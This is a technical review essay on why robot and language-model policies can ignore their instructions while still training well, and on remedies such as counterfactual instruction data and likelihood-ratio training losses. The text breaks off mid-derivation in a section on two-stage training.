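# Grounding remedies from embodied agents applied to language-model agents and instruction tuning

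## How a model can ignore its instruction and still train well

Many AI systems take an instruction in ordinary language along with other input, such as a camera image or a document, and the instruction should determine what the system does with that input. Conditioning is the dependence of a model's output on a given part of its input, here the instruction. A model is instruction-blind if its output barely changes when the instruction changes. Such a model can still reach a low training loss and a high benchmark score, because in much training data the rest of the input is nearly enough to predict the right output, so the failure can go unnoticed. The problem is most visible in embodied agents, which are robots and simulated bodies that act on what they see and on a language instruction, and roboticists have developed several remedies for it. Language models also fail to follow instructions,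 though not always for the same reason, and some of the methods researchers use on them closely resemble the robotic ones.

### Learning from demonstrations and from preferences

Many embodied agents learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while the robot records its camera images and movements. A model then learns to give the recorded action, a, a high probability given the camera images, v, and the instruction, ℓ. Training adjusts the policy π, the rule that turns inputs into actions, to minimise the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ) over the recorded data. This average falls whenever the policy predicts the recorded actions better, whether or not it uses ℓ to do so.

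Vision-and-language navigation is an early case. In the Room-to-Room task, an agent gets a route in English and has to move through a map built from images of a real home to the right spot. Work on robot arms now centres on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision-language models fine-tuned to output robot actions. The field is under four years old, and most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters (Kadam, 2026). *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam's survey, also reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

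Instruction tuning, the language-model counterpart, fine-tunes a model on instructions paired with good responses, which are text rather than actions. Preference optimisation usually follows. Each training example has two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. One method first fits a separate reward model to the labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes how such a reward model can lower its loss by relying on incidental features of the responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

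### The shortcut and its size

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, attribute the problem to the structure of robot data. Each demonstration has many frames, each with its own image and action, but only one instruction. Demonstrations with different instructions seldom contain similar-looking frames, so the image nearly determines the instruction. For example, if a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore fits the data almost as well as one that uses it.

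Information theory gives the size of "almost":

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures in bits how much information the instruction adds about the action once the scene is known. H(ℓ | v) is the entropy of the instruction given the scene, or how uncertain the instruction is when only the scene is known. H(ℓ | v, a) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is also known. It cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality. If the instruction is easy to guess from the scene, H(ℓ | v) is small, and the instruction can add little information about the action.

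I(a; ℓ | v) is also the gap in average training loss between the best policy that ignores the instruction ℓ, which reaches H(a | v), and the best policy that sees both ℓ and v, which reaches H(a | v, ℓ). This gap can't exceed H(ℓ | v), so if H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the instruction-blind policy's loss is within ε of the full policy's.

If every demonstration at a kitchen counter with a mug and a bowl carries the instruction "pick up the mug", H(ℓ | v) is 0 bits and a policy can ignore the instruction without losing accuracy. If half the demonstrations say "mug" and half say "bowl", the entropy is 1 bit, and a policy that ignores the instruction is right half the time. With a 95 to 5 split, the entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, and a policy that always reaches for the mug is right 95% of the time. It will also score 95% on a test set with the same proportions,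 and anyone who doesn't know the split will mistake that for instruction following. The entropy is only an upper bound on how much information the instruction gives about the action. If two equally likely instructions call for the same movement, the entropy is 1 bit, but knowing the instruction doesn't help predict the action.

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, has four suites of ten tasks that differ in how much the instruction matters. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the instruction carries up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. In the other suites, the layout mostly identifies the task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a small policy trained with and without language input. Without language, success on Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks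 at random. Success on the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots in which each scene identifies its task, removing the language raised success by about 2.7 points.

A harsher test changes the instruction instead of removing it. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept the starting scene fixed and gave OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA, the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene. On the Goal suite, the policy completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes. On the Object suite, where each target comes with its own set of distractors, it did so in only 0 to 1% and kept completing the scene's usual task. A single policy that they trained on all the suites scored 98% on Goal and 0% on Object, so the same weights can follow instructions in some scenes and ignore them in others.

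A model need not take the shortcut whenever the data allow it. *APT* (2026) argues plausibly that gradient descent favours the shortcut when the part of the model that produces actions starts from random weights, since a vision-only policy is simpler. But a direct attempt to induce the shortcut failed. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square, one colour per task, into the corner of every training image from the Goal suite, so that the image completely identified the task and H(ℓ | v) was zero. The resulting policy still obeyed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a control trained without squares. Their explanation is that the base model could already read language, so that pathway fitted the data first and left no error to teach the model about the square. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one run of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small number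 of added weights. A language model also starts instruction tuning already able to read, which is some reason to expect it to ignore its instructions less.

The training recipe also matters. In the same study, π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, completed the swapped-in task in 28% of Object episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

### The log ratio

The mutual information is an average over a whole dataset. For a single example the corresponding quantity is the log ratio:

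log₂ [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ]

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability with the instruction to its probability without it. It is positive when the instruction makes the output more likely, negative when the instruction makes it less likely, and zero when the instruction makes no difference. Some methods compute the denominator with a different instruction ℓ′ instead of no instruction.

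For the 95/5 counter, suppose the full policy is always certain and correct, and the blind policy gives the mug 95% probability and the bowl 5%. The log ratio is 0.07 bits on a "mug" example and 4.32 bits on a "bowl" example. The weighted average is the 0.29 bits found earlier, and three quarters of it comes from the "bowl" examples, which make up only 5% of the data. Ordinary training on such data therefore rewards the model very little for using the instruction, except on those rare examples.

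Most methods for making a model depend on its instruction raise the log ratio in some form, by changing the data, the loss or the way they pick outputs. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026), for example, builds it into the training objective of a robot policy. If the denominator is the best possible prediction without the instruction, the average log ratio over the training data cannot exceed H(ℓ | v). A larger average must come from a poorer denominator or from different data, such as data with counterfactual instructions, which someone could have given in the same situation and which call for different behaviour.

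Language researchers arrived at the same measure while studying how hard their datasets were. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) fine-tunes one copy of a model with the input and one without it, then compares the log probabilities they give to the correct answer. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied this to preference data. In a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes, a small model could extract 0.117 bits about which of two answers people preferred, and 0.066 bits from the difference in length alone, which a model can use without reading the question. Dropping pairs in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other, then training with DPO on the rest, cut the average response from 108.8 words to 56.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

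DPO also uses a log ratio, which is easy to confuse with this one. DPO's ratio compares the model being trained with an earlier reference copy, and both receive the full prompt. Training can therefore raise the ratio without making the model depend more on the instruction.

### Sensitive and still wrong

Good conditioning requires both sensitivity, meaning that the output changes when the instruction's meaning changes, and invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when only the wording changes. A model that ignores its instruction is perfectly invariant, so it will look better than it is on a test made only of paraphrases.

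Current VLAs ignore some changes in instructions that should affect their behavior. Wulff (2026) tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* and found that both reacted little to abstract rephrasing, as they should, but also reacted little to instructions that named objects absent from the scene. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to changes in direction words.

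A strong reaction to a changed instruction doesn't prove that a model understands it either. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested those two VLAs and two world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. They kept the Object scenes of LIBERO unchanged but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies went for the newly named object in 0.5 to 13.0% of trials and for the old one in 86.5 to 98.3%. Tests on real robots gave similar results. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the same suite from 98.2% to 64.9%. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of the two VLAs recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. Perhaps most tellingly, the predicted actions generally shifted more in response to a random sentence than to a valid change of target.

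(π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of these trials, against Xie and Alanwar's 28% on the same suite. Such figures depend on the checkpoint and on the choice of swaps, and small differences between papers probably mean little.)

A model's sensitivity to its instruction can also depend on the image. In a diagnostic reported in *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly separate movements when the model was given the image that belonged with them, but the separation largely disappeared when it was given another image from the same scene.

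A policy can also use its instruction correctly and still fail for another reason. Chen and colleagues built a variant with a weaker image encoder that identified the Goal task every time but completed it in only 37.0% of trials. It failed because it lacked the visual detail to carry out the task, so more attention to language would not have helped.

So a remedy that only pushes outputs apart when instructions differ has the wrong objective, since giving the model a random sentence already changes its output. The log ratio is better because it concerns the probability of the correct output. It does not improve invariance, which needs separate training or at least a separate test.

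### The early evidence from navigation

Researchers have suspected since 2018 that agents were using only half their input. That year, *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk) retrained published navigation models with one kind of input blanked out. On Room-to-Room, an agent that never received the route reached the goal in 30.6% of trials in houses it had trained in, compared with 38.6% for the full model. In unfamiliar houses the gap was wider, at 13.3% compared with 21.8%. In a related task, the agent has to walk to the object that a question is about. The agent without the question stopped 4.11 metres from the target, slightly closer than the full model, which stopped 4.17 metres away.

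Removing the images could also improve performance. An agent given the route instructions without images beat the full model in unfamiliar houses, 22.1% to 19.6%, but only when training kept every agent on the correct path regardless of its predictions. When the agents trained by following their own choices, including mistakes, the full model did much better than the agent without images.

Thomason and colleagues recommended that every new paper report such single-input baselines. They are easy to run and show how well a model can score on a dataset without one of its inputs. But they cannot show whether a particular model trained with both inputs ignores its instruction. Testing that requires changing the instruction and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

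### When the rest of the input predicts the instruction

For a language model, v is the input other than the instruction, such as a film review, a pair of sentences, or a long report. How far the shortcut carries over depends on how well that material predicts the instruction.

In a classification dataset, the input predicts the instruction very well. If film reviews only ever come with the question of whether the review is positive, a model can identify the task from the text alone, and H(ℓ | v) is close to zero. Much early instruction-tuning data had this form, with many inputs for each instruction. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MUFFIN*, argue that this leaves models over-sensitive to the input and prone to miss explicit requirements such as a word limit. They instead collected about 46 instructions for each input, which would raise H(ℓ | v) to about 5.5 bits if all were equally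 likely. Models trained on this data outperformed those trained on earlier datasets on three of four benchmarks. The dataset pairs many instructions with one text, much as the Goal suite pairs many instructions with one scene.

In an open chat, unlike in the robot's case, the instruction is nearly the whole input. If someone asks for the name of the highest mountain in the world, there is no scene from which to guess the task, so a model that ignored the request could hardly produce a relevant answer, let alone reach a low training loss. The robot's shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain why a chat model breaks an instruction. It becomes a more plausible explanation as the input includes more material besides the request, as when a one-line instruction follows a long document that looks like something to summarize.

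## Counterfactual instructions for robots that navigate

A policy that can guess its instruction from the scene needs training data that pairs one scene with several instructions. Navigation researchers, however, began generating extra training examples because they had too few. Room-to-Room has about 14,000 training instructions, while its houses contain more than 200,000 possible paths. A 2018 method picked unused paths at random and had a "speaker" model, trained on the human examples, write an instruction for each. *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random choice with an adversarial sampler, whose reward is the navigator's training loss. The sampler learns to propose paths that the navigator handles badly, and the navigator then trains on them. Adding 17,000 random paths raised a simple navigator's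 success rate in houses it had trained in from 39.4% to 43.7%, while adding 17,000 adversarial paths raised it to 48.2%. In unfamiliar houses, the rate rose from 22.1% to 22.6% and 24.2%, respectively. "Counterfactual" here means a route that nobody in the dataset took, with an instruction written afterwards to fit it. The method does not ensure that the navigator sees the same view under two different instructions. A path can also seem hard only because the speaker described it badly, though the gains suggest that this was not usually the case.

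*Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses "counterfactual" in yet another sense, for an altered scene paired with the original instruction and path. It trains three models together. A follower turns an instruction into a path, a speaker turns the path back into an instruction, and any mismatch with the original instruction counts as an error for both. A creator blends visual features from another house into the scene, and is penalized for changes that would make the instruction and path no longer fit. This teaches the follower which parts of a scene to ignore, which may weaken a visual shortcut, but it is nearly the reverse of changing the instruction in a fixed scene. The method worked well as data augmentation. In unfamiliar houses, the altered scenes alone raised a stronger navigator's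 success rate from 29.9% to 41.7%, and the full system reached 43.5%. Fu and colleagues' sampler had raised the same navigator's success rate to 38.8%.

### New endings for old trajectories

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the instruction and keeps the scene. It starts from recordings of several kinds of robot driving around indoors and outdoors, which contain images and movements but no language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, supplies the language.

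A simple rule first cuts each trajectory wherever the robot's heading changes sharply and labels each piece with one of six commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The cuts mark decision points, where the robot could plausibly have done something else. Gemini also uses images from the whole trajectory to write instructions describing what the robot did, then discards those that contradict the sequence of commands.

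At each decision point, Gemini receives the camera image, the instructions that fit the real trajectory and the simple commands. It proposes a different instruction that the robot could have followed from there and the simple command that would carry it out. For example, if the robot turned right towards a hallway, the new instruction might be to go to a door on the left, and the command would be "turn left".

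The new instruction needs movements to go with it. Vision-language models are poor at producing movements directly, so a much smaller policy, trained on the recorded images and the simple commands, predicts the next eight movements for a given command. The cutting rule computed every command from the movements themselves, so the command helps predict the movements whatever the image shows. This makes the policy unlikely to become instruction-blind. It still needs the image to turn left without hitting a wall.

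Glossop and colleagues attach the eight movements to the original trajectory as an alternative ending. They also label the frames leading up to the branch with the new instruction. The old and new instructions call for the same movements in those frames, so they differ mainly at the branch. No camera recorded the new route, so the policy never trains on what the robot would have seen further along it. After filtering, the dataset had 16,000 trajectories with 65,000 descriptive instructions and 86,000 counterfactual endings. Glossop and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model into a VLA.

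### A lower bound on the mutual information

The entropy H(ℓ | v) puts a ceiling on what an instruction can add. Glossop and colleagues derive a floor. With c for the simple command that matches a movement:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ I(c; ℓ | v) = H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

The inequality holds if the movement a determines the command c, since summarising a movement cannot add information about the instruction. H(c | v) measures how varied the commands are at a given view, and H(c | ℓ, v) measures how uncertain the command remains once the full instruction is also known. CAST raises H(c | v) by giving one view several commands, and keeps H(c | ℓ, v) low by tying each new instruction to a single command. If four commands are equally common at some view and the instruction always determines which one applies, the floor is 2 bits. If labelling noise made the command wrong 30% of the time, with the errors spread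 evenly over the other three commands, the floor would drop to about 0.64 bits.

Glossop and colleagues call the link between their procedure and these quantities heuristic, which seems right. They measure neither term. The derivation treats the command as computed from the movement, whereas the pipeline generates the new movements from the commands, using a small policy that may not always follow them. They also explicitly assume that more mutual information in the data produces a better instruction follower. This need not hold, because the floor would be just as high if every instruction to go left came with a right turn and vice versa.

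### Results on real robots

Many of the labels were wrong. Eleven people judged 440 of them, and a label counted as correct only if it named things that were there and correctly described the robot's motion and how the two were related. About 60% of the descriptive instructions and about 70% of the counterfactual ones passed. Some counterfactual endings failed because the robot would have hit something.

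For the driving tests, Glossop and colleagues wrote 27 instructions for an office hallway, a kitchen and common area, and a public park, and ran each five times. For "Move to the tree", the robot had to get within half a metre of the tree, and for "Move along the white wall", it had to stay within a metre of the wall for at least two metres. Other instructions, such as "move to the left of the chair", depended on a spatial relation. They mainly compared their model with an identical VLA trained only on the descriptive instructions. The counts below are totals of the results for each instruction.

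| Successful trials | VLA with counterfactual data | VLA without it | Vision-language model choosing commands live | Smaller network with counterfactual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Move along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| Spatial relations | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| All | 68 of 135 | 23 of 135 | 26 of 135 | 44 of 135 |

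Glossop and colleagues report an overall gain of 27 percentage points, but their individual results add up to a gain of 33 points, from 17% to 50%. The improvement is large either way, and it is largest for instructions such as "move along the benches", which a robot is unlikely to follow by luck just by driving around sensibly. The results for spatial relations are puzzling. The VLA trained without counterfactual data passed a pillar on the requested side, left or right, in all ten trials, which a policy that ignored instructions could hardly do from the same starting point. The VLA trained with the data succeeded in two out of ten.

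The other columns help show where the gain comes from. In the live version, a vision-language model picks one of the six commands at each moment and the small policy carries it out. This uses nearly the same components as CAST, but no model is trained on the result. It did barely better than the VLA trained without counterfactual data. The live planner's older Gemini model may be part of the reason, but the planner also had to choose each command before seeing where it would lead. The smaller network has no pretrained vision-language model, but when trained with the counterfactual data it beat the full VLA trained without that data.

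The strongest competing system was CoNVOI, an earlier system that prompts a vision-language model to choose a route through numbered points on the image and uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. On the indoor object tasks, it succeeded 20 times in 30, compared with 21 for the new VLA. On the indoor tasks of moving along or between things, it succeeded 6 times, compared with 19 for the VLA.

On six hallway tasks, the VLA succeeded in 63% of trials by day and by night, but in only 37% to 43% when a person walked in front of the robot. It often avoided the person and then failed to resume the task. This weakness probably comes from the missing images, though slow inference may also contribute.

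The same recipe worked on a robot arm. The simple commands are subtasks such as "move the corn to the plate", and Gemini produced 500,000 counterfactual instructions for 60,000 recorded trajectories. Without distracting objects on the table, the VLA with counterfactual data succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the one without it in 32. The shortcut account predicts such a small difference when the table allows only one plausible task. With distractors, Glossop and colleagues report 35 successes against 19, though their six task results add up to 32 rather than 35. The VLA without counterfactual data followed the instruction to put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials, but never followed the instructions to put it in the pot or on the cloth.

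### When the instruction changes halfway

CAST adds contrasts wherever the robot happened to turn. That may not be where the policy needs them, because a policy can follow its instruction at the start of a task and ignore it later. On LIBERO's Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT almost always carried out a newly chosen task when Xie and Alanwar gave it the instruction from the outset. In *ReSteer* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues let policies begin one Goal task and then switched the instruction to another. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 25% of cases and π0.5 in 40%, although both succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks. In a similar test in *DeRail* (2026), switching later sharply reduced π0.5's success, from 90.0% when the switch came after 10 steps to 34.4% after 25.

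By then the instruction can usually be predicted from the scene. In nearly every demonstration where the arm is already hovering over the bowl, it is about to pick up the bowl, so H(ℓ | v) is small at that moment even if all ten tasks were equally likely at the start.

ReSteer looks for such moments by sampling the policy's own actions. In each state, it draws 32 actions per instruction and estimates the mutual information between instruction and action, which measures how much the policy's actions depend on the instruction in that state. It concentrates new data where the estimate is low. To build an example, it takes the arm's current position in one task, finds a nearby position at the same stage of a demonstration of another task, moves the arm there in a straight line, and continues with the new task. ReSteer fine-tunes the policy on successful examples, has it practise switching tasks,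 and then fine-tunes it again using only its own successes.

Chen and colleagues justify the search by arguing that if two instructions produce nearly the same distribution of actions in some state, switching between them there cannot redirect the robot. When the two tasks require different movements at that point, low mutual information therefore rules out successful switching, though high mutual information does not guarantee it. Two tasks that both begin by opening the same drawer would also give low mutual information, but this would not indicate a problem. Across models and training variants, estimated mutual information correlated with measured switching success at r = 0.74.

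In simulation, the generated data raised switching success by 8.8 points, and the whole procedure raised it by about 11. Chen and colleagues also built a version of CAST for the arm, with only the first few movements of each new behaviour, and it helped less. They attribute this to the missing rest of the trajectory, which fits the trouble Glossop and colleagues' robot had after pedestrians interrupted it. On a real arm in a mock kitchen, switching succeeded in 33% of trials after ordinary fine-tuning and 73% after ReSteer, while success on single tasks fell from 90% to 85%. The evidence that the data must go to the low-information states is weaker. On the real arm, choosing those states gave 80% success on one switch, compared with 75% for states chosen at random.

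Chen and colleagues also warn that a high value does not mean the policy succeeded. In some states, different instructions led the policy to clearly different actions that were all wrong. In others, the instruction made the policy confident about a single wrong action. A robot that fetches the bowl whenever someone asks for the mug, and the mug whenever someone asks for the bowl, would score a full bit. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing by the total uncertainty in the actions, which corrects for erratic policies, but this robot would still get a perfect score.

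### Where the correct behaviour comes from

Each new instruction needs a behaviour that carries it out, and most of the engineering in these methods goes into producing that behaviour. Tests on driving models show why this matters. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each model two feasible but incompatible instructions in the same traffic scene, such as turning left and going straight on. In its main simulator, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart under the other instruction. The paper recommends training on both alternatives and rewarding the correct choice, not just any difference between the two trajectories. *SimLingo* (2025) had already added synthetic pairs of instructions and actions to a driving model's training, which raised its success on a test of such instructions from 28.2% to 73.0%. SimLingo was also among the few models that completed both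 instructions in any pair in *Language2Drive*, although no model in the main simulator did so under all three wordings tested.

A simulator can supply the behaviour if someone builds the scenes. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, generate scenes in which several goals are possible from the same starting position, and check in simulation that the robot can grasp and place the objects. Training on the resulting demonstrations raised one world-action model's success in new scenes from 11% to 48%. With recorded data, it is often impossible to recreate the scene as it was when the robot filmed it. A policy can also supply its own examples. *DeRail* steers a policy at run time so that it switches tasks more often, then fine-tunes it on the successful runs. This worked better than fine-tuning on an equal number of the policy's unassisted successes.

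Ji and colleagues also found a way to train models on new instructions, at least for some tasks, using only the movements in the original demonstrations. They pair an old image with a new instruction and mark which object the instruction refers to. During training, a small linear layer predicts that object from the model's internal activations, and the whole model is updated to reduce the prediction error. On a benchmark of changed instructions, this raised the same model's success from 5.1% to 65.1%. In a test on a real robot, all the demonstrations showed the arm pressing a red button. After this training, three models pressed the green or blue button on request in every trial.

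This is an exception to the need for a new behaviour, but probably a limited one. Pressing a green button takes the same skill as pressing a red one, so the model only had to learn where to apply it. Marking the object would not be enough for an instruction to press the button twice or to avoid it. The extra training also lowered one model's rate of successful grasps in a placement test from 95.2% to 64.4%.

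Text looks much easier. Given a film review and a new instruction to list the actors it mentions, a language model can write the whole new response. It needs no small policy to produce movements, and no images are missing after the branch. This makes it easy to give one text many instructions, as Lou and colleagues did. One can also start from the response and write an instruction that it answers, as the speaker models do with paths. Preference training can require even less writing, because two instructions can be paired so that each existing response is right for one and wrong for the other.

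The response still has to be correct, though, and this is easier to check for a robot, because a camera or a simulator can usually establish whether the mug ended up on the shelf. For text, a program can check a word limit or a required format, but whether a summary suits a reader with no legal training is a matter of judgement, and a second language model that judges it may overlook the same problems as the first. There is also some risk that a model that writes its own training responses will reinforce its existing errors. For example, if it tends to summarise any long report, even when the instruction asks only for the dates, some of the training responses will be summaries too. CAST avoids this by breaking the new instruction down into a command that a simpler policy reliably obeys. For text, the nearest equivalents would be to split the request into smaller steps, use a stronger model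 to write the responses, or discard responses that fail a check.

A language model that works through a browser has a problem more like the robot's. It can write its first click for a new instruction, but the website determines what page appears next. If the original session went to the refund form and the new instruction is to change the delivery address, no recording shows the address page. Somebody has to run the new task on the live site or a copy and check that the address changed.

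## Contrastive and likelihood-ratio training in embodied agents

Producing a correct behaviour for every new instruction takes a lot of work, so some researchers keep the demonstrations they have and change the training loss instead. Navigation researchers tried this early with contrastive losses, which raise the score of matched pairs relative to mismatched ones. *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) added three such losses to the usual imitation and reinforcement learning.

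For a given path, a positive is another route between the same two points with at most 1.2 times as many steps as the shortest one. A negative is a route between those points with at least 1.4 times as many steps, or a path from another example. For an instruction, the positives are rewordings, and the negatives are other instructions or the same instruction with its parts shuffled or repeated. The remaining loss treats neighbouring parts of an instruction as matched and distant parts as mismatched. All three have the form

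L = log[1 + Σⱼ exp(γwⱼ(sⱼ − 0.25)) · Σᵢ exp(−γwᵢ(sᵢ − 0.75))]

where sⱼ is the similarity between the model's representations of the example and negative j, sᵢ is the similarity to positive i, and γ is a fixed scale. The weights w are larger for pairs that are further from where they should be. The loss falls as positives rise above 0.75 and negatives drop below 0.25.

The gains were modest. On Room-to-Room's test houses, a strong navigator's success rate rose from 63% to 64%, and a score that also penalises detours rose from 57 to 59. On a version of Room-to-Room with longer routes, success in unfamiliar houses rose from 41.2% to 44.4%.

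These losses compare paths with other paths and instructions with other instructions. None of them scores the same path under two different instructions, so an agent could learn distinct representations of two instructions and still act the same way on both. Jiang and colleagues later found vision-language-action models (VLAs) with much the same problem.

### Robot policies trained without instructions

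LangForce targets the link between instruction and action. Lian and colleagues first measured how well a vision-language-action (VLA) model performs when trained without instructions. Their model connects Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, to an action head that generates movements.

On RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 tabletop tasks, the policy without language succeeded in 44.7% of trials and the ordinary policy in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, the gap could be due to chance, and the policy without language did better on ten tasks.

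As in Chen and colleagues' test of a smaller policy, training without language on LIBERO greatly reduced success only on the Goal suite, from 97.4% to 9.8%. Success on the other suites stayed at 86.0% or higher. So ordinary training, without a special loss, was enough to make the model use its instructions when the data required it.

The last of these experiments used two large collections of real-robot recordings for training and SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different, for testing. The training loss was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. Lian and colleagues call these comparable, though the first is more than 50% higher. In SimplerEnv, the policy without language almost never succeeded, which they treat as the key evidence for a visual shortcut. This result does show that a policy can fit its training data fairly well and still fail elsewhere. But the ordinary policy, trained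 with language, succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv trials, so it is very unlikely to have relied on vision alone. On this benchmark, LangForce improves a model that probably already made some use of its instructions.

### Two token orders and a log ratio

By Bayes' rule, the log ratio can be written in terms of the instruction's probability:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v)

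The right-hand side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. This form is convenient because a vision-language model already assigns probabilities to text.

LangForce adds 64 learned query tokens to the vision-language model's vocabulary. The action head's only input from the model is the internal activations at these tokens, so the instruction can affect the movement only through them. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries can use. One training branch puts the image first, then the instruction, then the queries, so the queries can use both the image and the instruction. The other puts the queries between the image and the instruction, so they can use only the image.

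The two branches share a vision-language model, and the action head learns to predict the recorded movements from each branch. In the vision-only branch, Lian and colleagues block the gradient of the action loss before it reaches the vision-language model, so only the action head learns which movements are habitual in a given scene.

The full loss is 0.7 times the action loss with the instruction, plus 0.3 times the action loss without it, minus 0.1 times

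R = log p(ℓ | v, q) − sg[log p(ℓ | v)]

Here q is the query activations in the vision-only branch, and sg is a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the bracketed term as a constant. Without the stop-gradient, the model could raise R by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image, which would damage its language ability. At run time the robot uses only the branch with the instruction, so inference is no slower than before.

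However, the stop-gradient also prevents the baseline term from influencing the weights, because it treats that term as a constant. Raising R therefore amounts to training the model to predict the instruction from the image and the queries. These queries receive information only from the image, so they cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. With ideal predictors, the two terms would be equal and R would be zero. Lian and colleagues use the queries in place of the action because the action head predicts movements from them, but in this branch those predictions are based on the image alone. The loss they implemented therefore differs from the log ratio that motivates it, and the case for it has to rest on the experiments.

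### Where LangForce's gains come from

In SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of trials, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Most of the gain came from two of the four tasks. Success rose from 54.2% to 79.2% on putting an eggplant in a basket, and from 50.0% to 63.8% on putting a carrot on a plate. Lian and colleagues also tested partial versions of LangForce.

| Version | Average success in SimplerEnv |
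|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% |
| Ordinary model, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Query tokens only | 57.5% |
| Both branches, without R | 61.3% |
| R, but no action loss in the vision-only branch | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

The queries and the two branches account for about half of the improvement, and R for the rest. The weight on R needs careful tuning, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 brought success back down to 61.6%. Predicting the instruction from the image did surprisingly little for the ordinary model, given how close that is to what R trains. One possible explanation is that R makes the queries keep visual details that distinguish tasks, which the other branch can then combine with the instruction, but the ablations do not test this.

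R also seems to protect the model's language ability. After ordinary robot training, the model answered a mathematics problem with gibberish, while the LangForce version solved it. The model trained to predict instructions from images remained fluent, but it answered a question about large language models with an instruction to pick up broccoli. These are only a few examples, and Lian and colleagues note that LangForce may still weaken the model's ability to converse about images.

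On RoboCasa, LangForce reached 52.6% success, against 47.8% for the ordinary model, but the results by task suggest that language explains only part of the gain. For moving objects off a placemat, success was 48.0% with LangForce, 38.0% with ordinary training and 32.5% without language, as expected if LangForce makes better use of the instruction. For tasks that end with closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave, the figures were 55.7%, 50.3% and 54.0%, so a policy that never saw an instruction achieved most of LangForce's gain over ordinary training.

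Tests on a real robot arm are more convincing. With four vegetables and 100 demonstrations of each in the same scene, LangForce picked and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, and the ordinary model did so in 71. In a test with coloured blocks, LangForce succeeded with a colour absent from the demonstrations in 9 of 30 trials, and the ordinary model in 2. But the training scenes for the blocks contained several colours at once, so training on them already encouraged attention to the instruction.

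Lian and colleagues also measured how well the models predict the Goal suite's instructions from images, but the result does not support the method. LangForce had an average loss of 9.47 nats per token, compared with 8.51 for the ordinary model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They interpret the higher loss as healthy uncertainty about the task. But if all ten instructions are equally likely, the true uncertainty is only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both models therefore predict this text very badly, and LangForce's higher loss is not a sign that it uses language better.

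### Vision first, language second

Two-stage training starts from the same use of Bayes' rule but separates the parts in time. In BayesVLA, from December 2025, Xu and colleagues first train a policy on images and movements alone, which learns what can be done in a scene. They then freeze it and train new layers that bring in the instruction, using the half of the data that they had held back. (For grasping, an existing grasp-prediction model takes the place of the vision-only policy.)

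They argue that a vision-only policy is no longer a shortcut if the first stage is meant to produce one. By the time language is introduced, the policy has already reached the lowest loss possible without it, so it can lower the loss further only by using the instruction.

The amount left to gain is still small, though. With f(v) for the frozen policy's representation of the image, Xu and colleagues derive

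I(a; ℓ | f(v)) ≤ I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ ε

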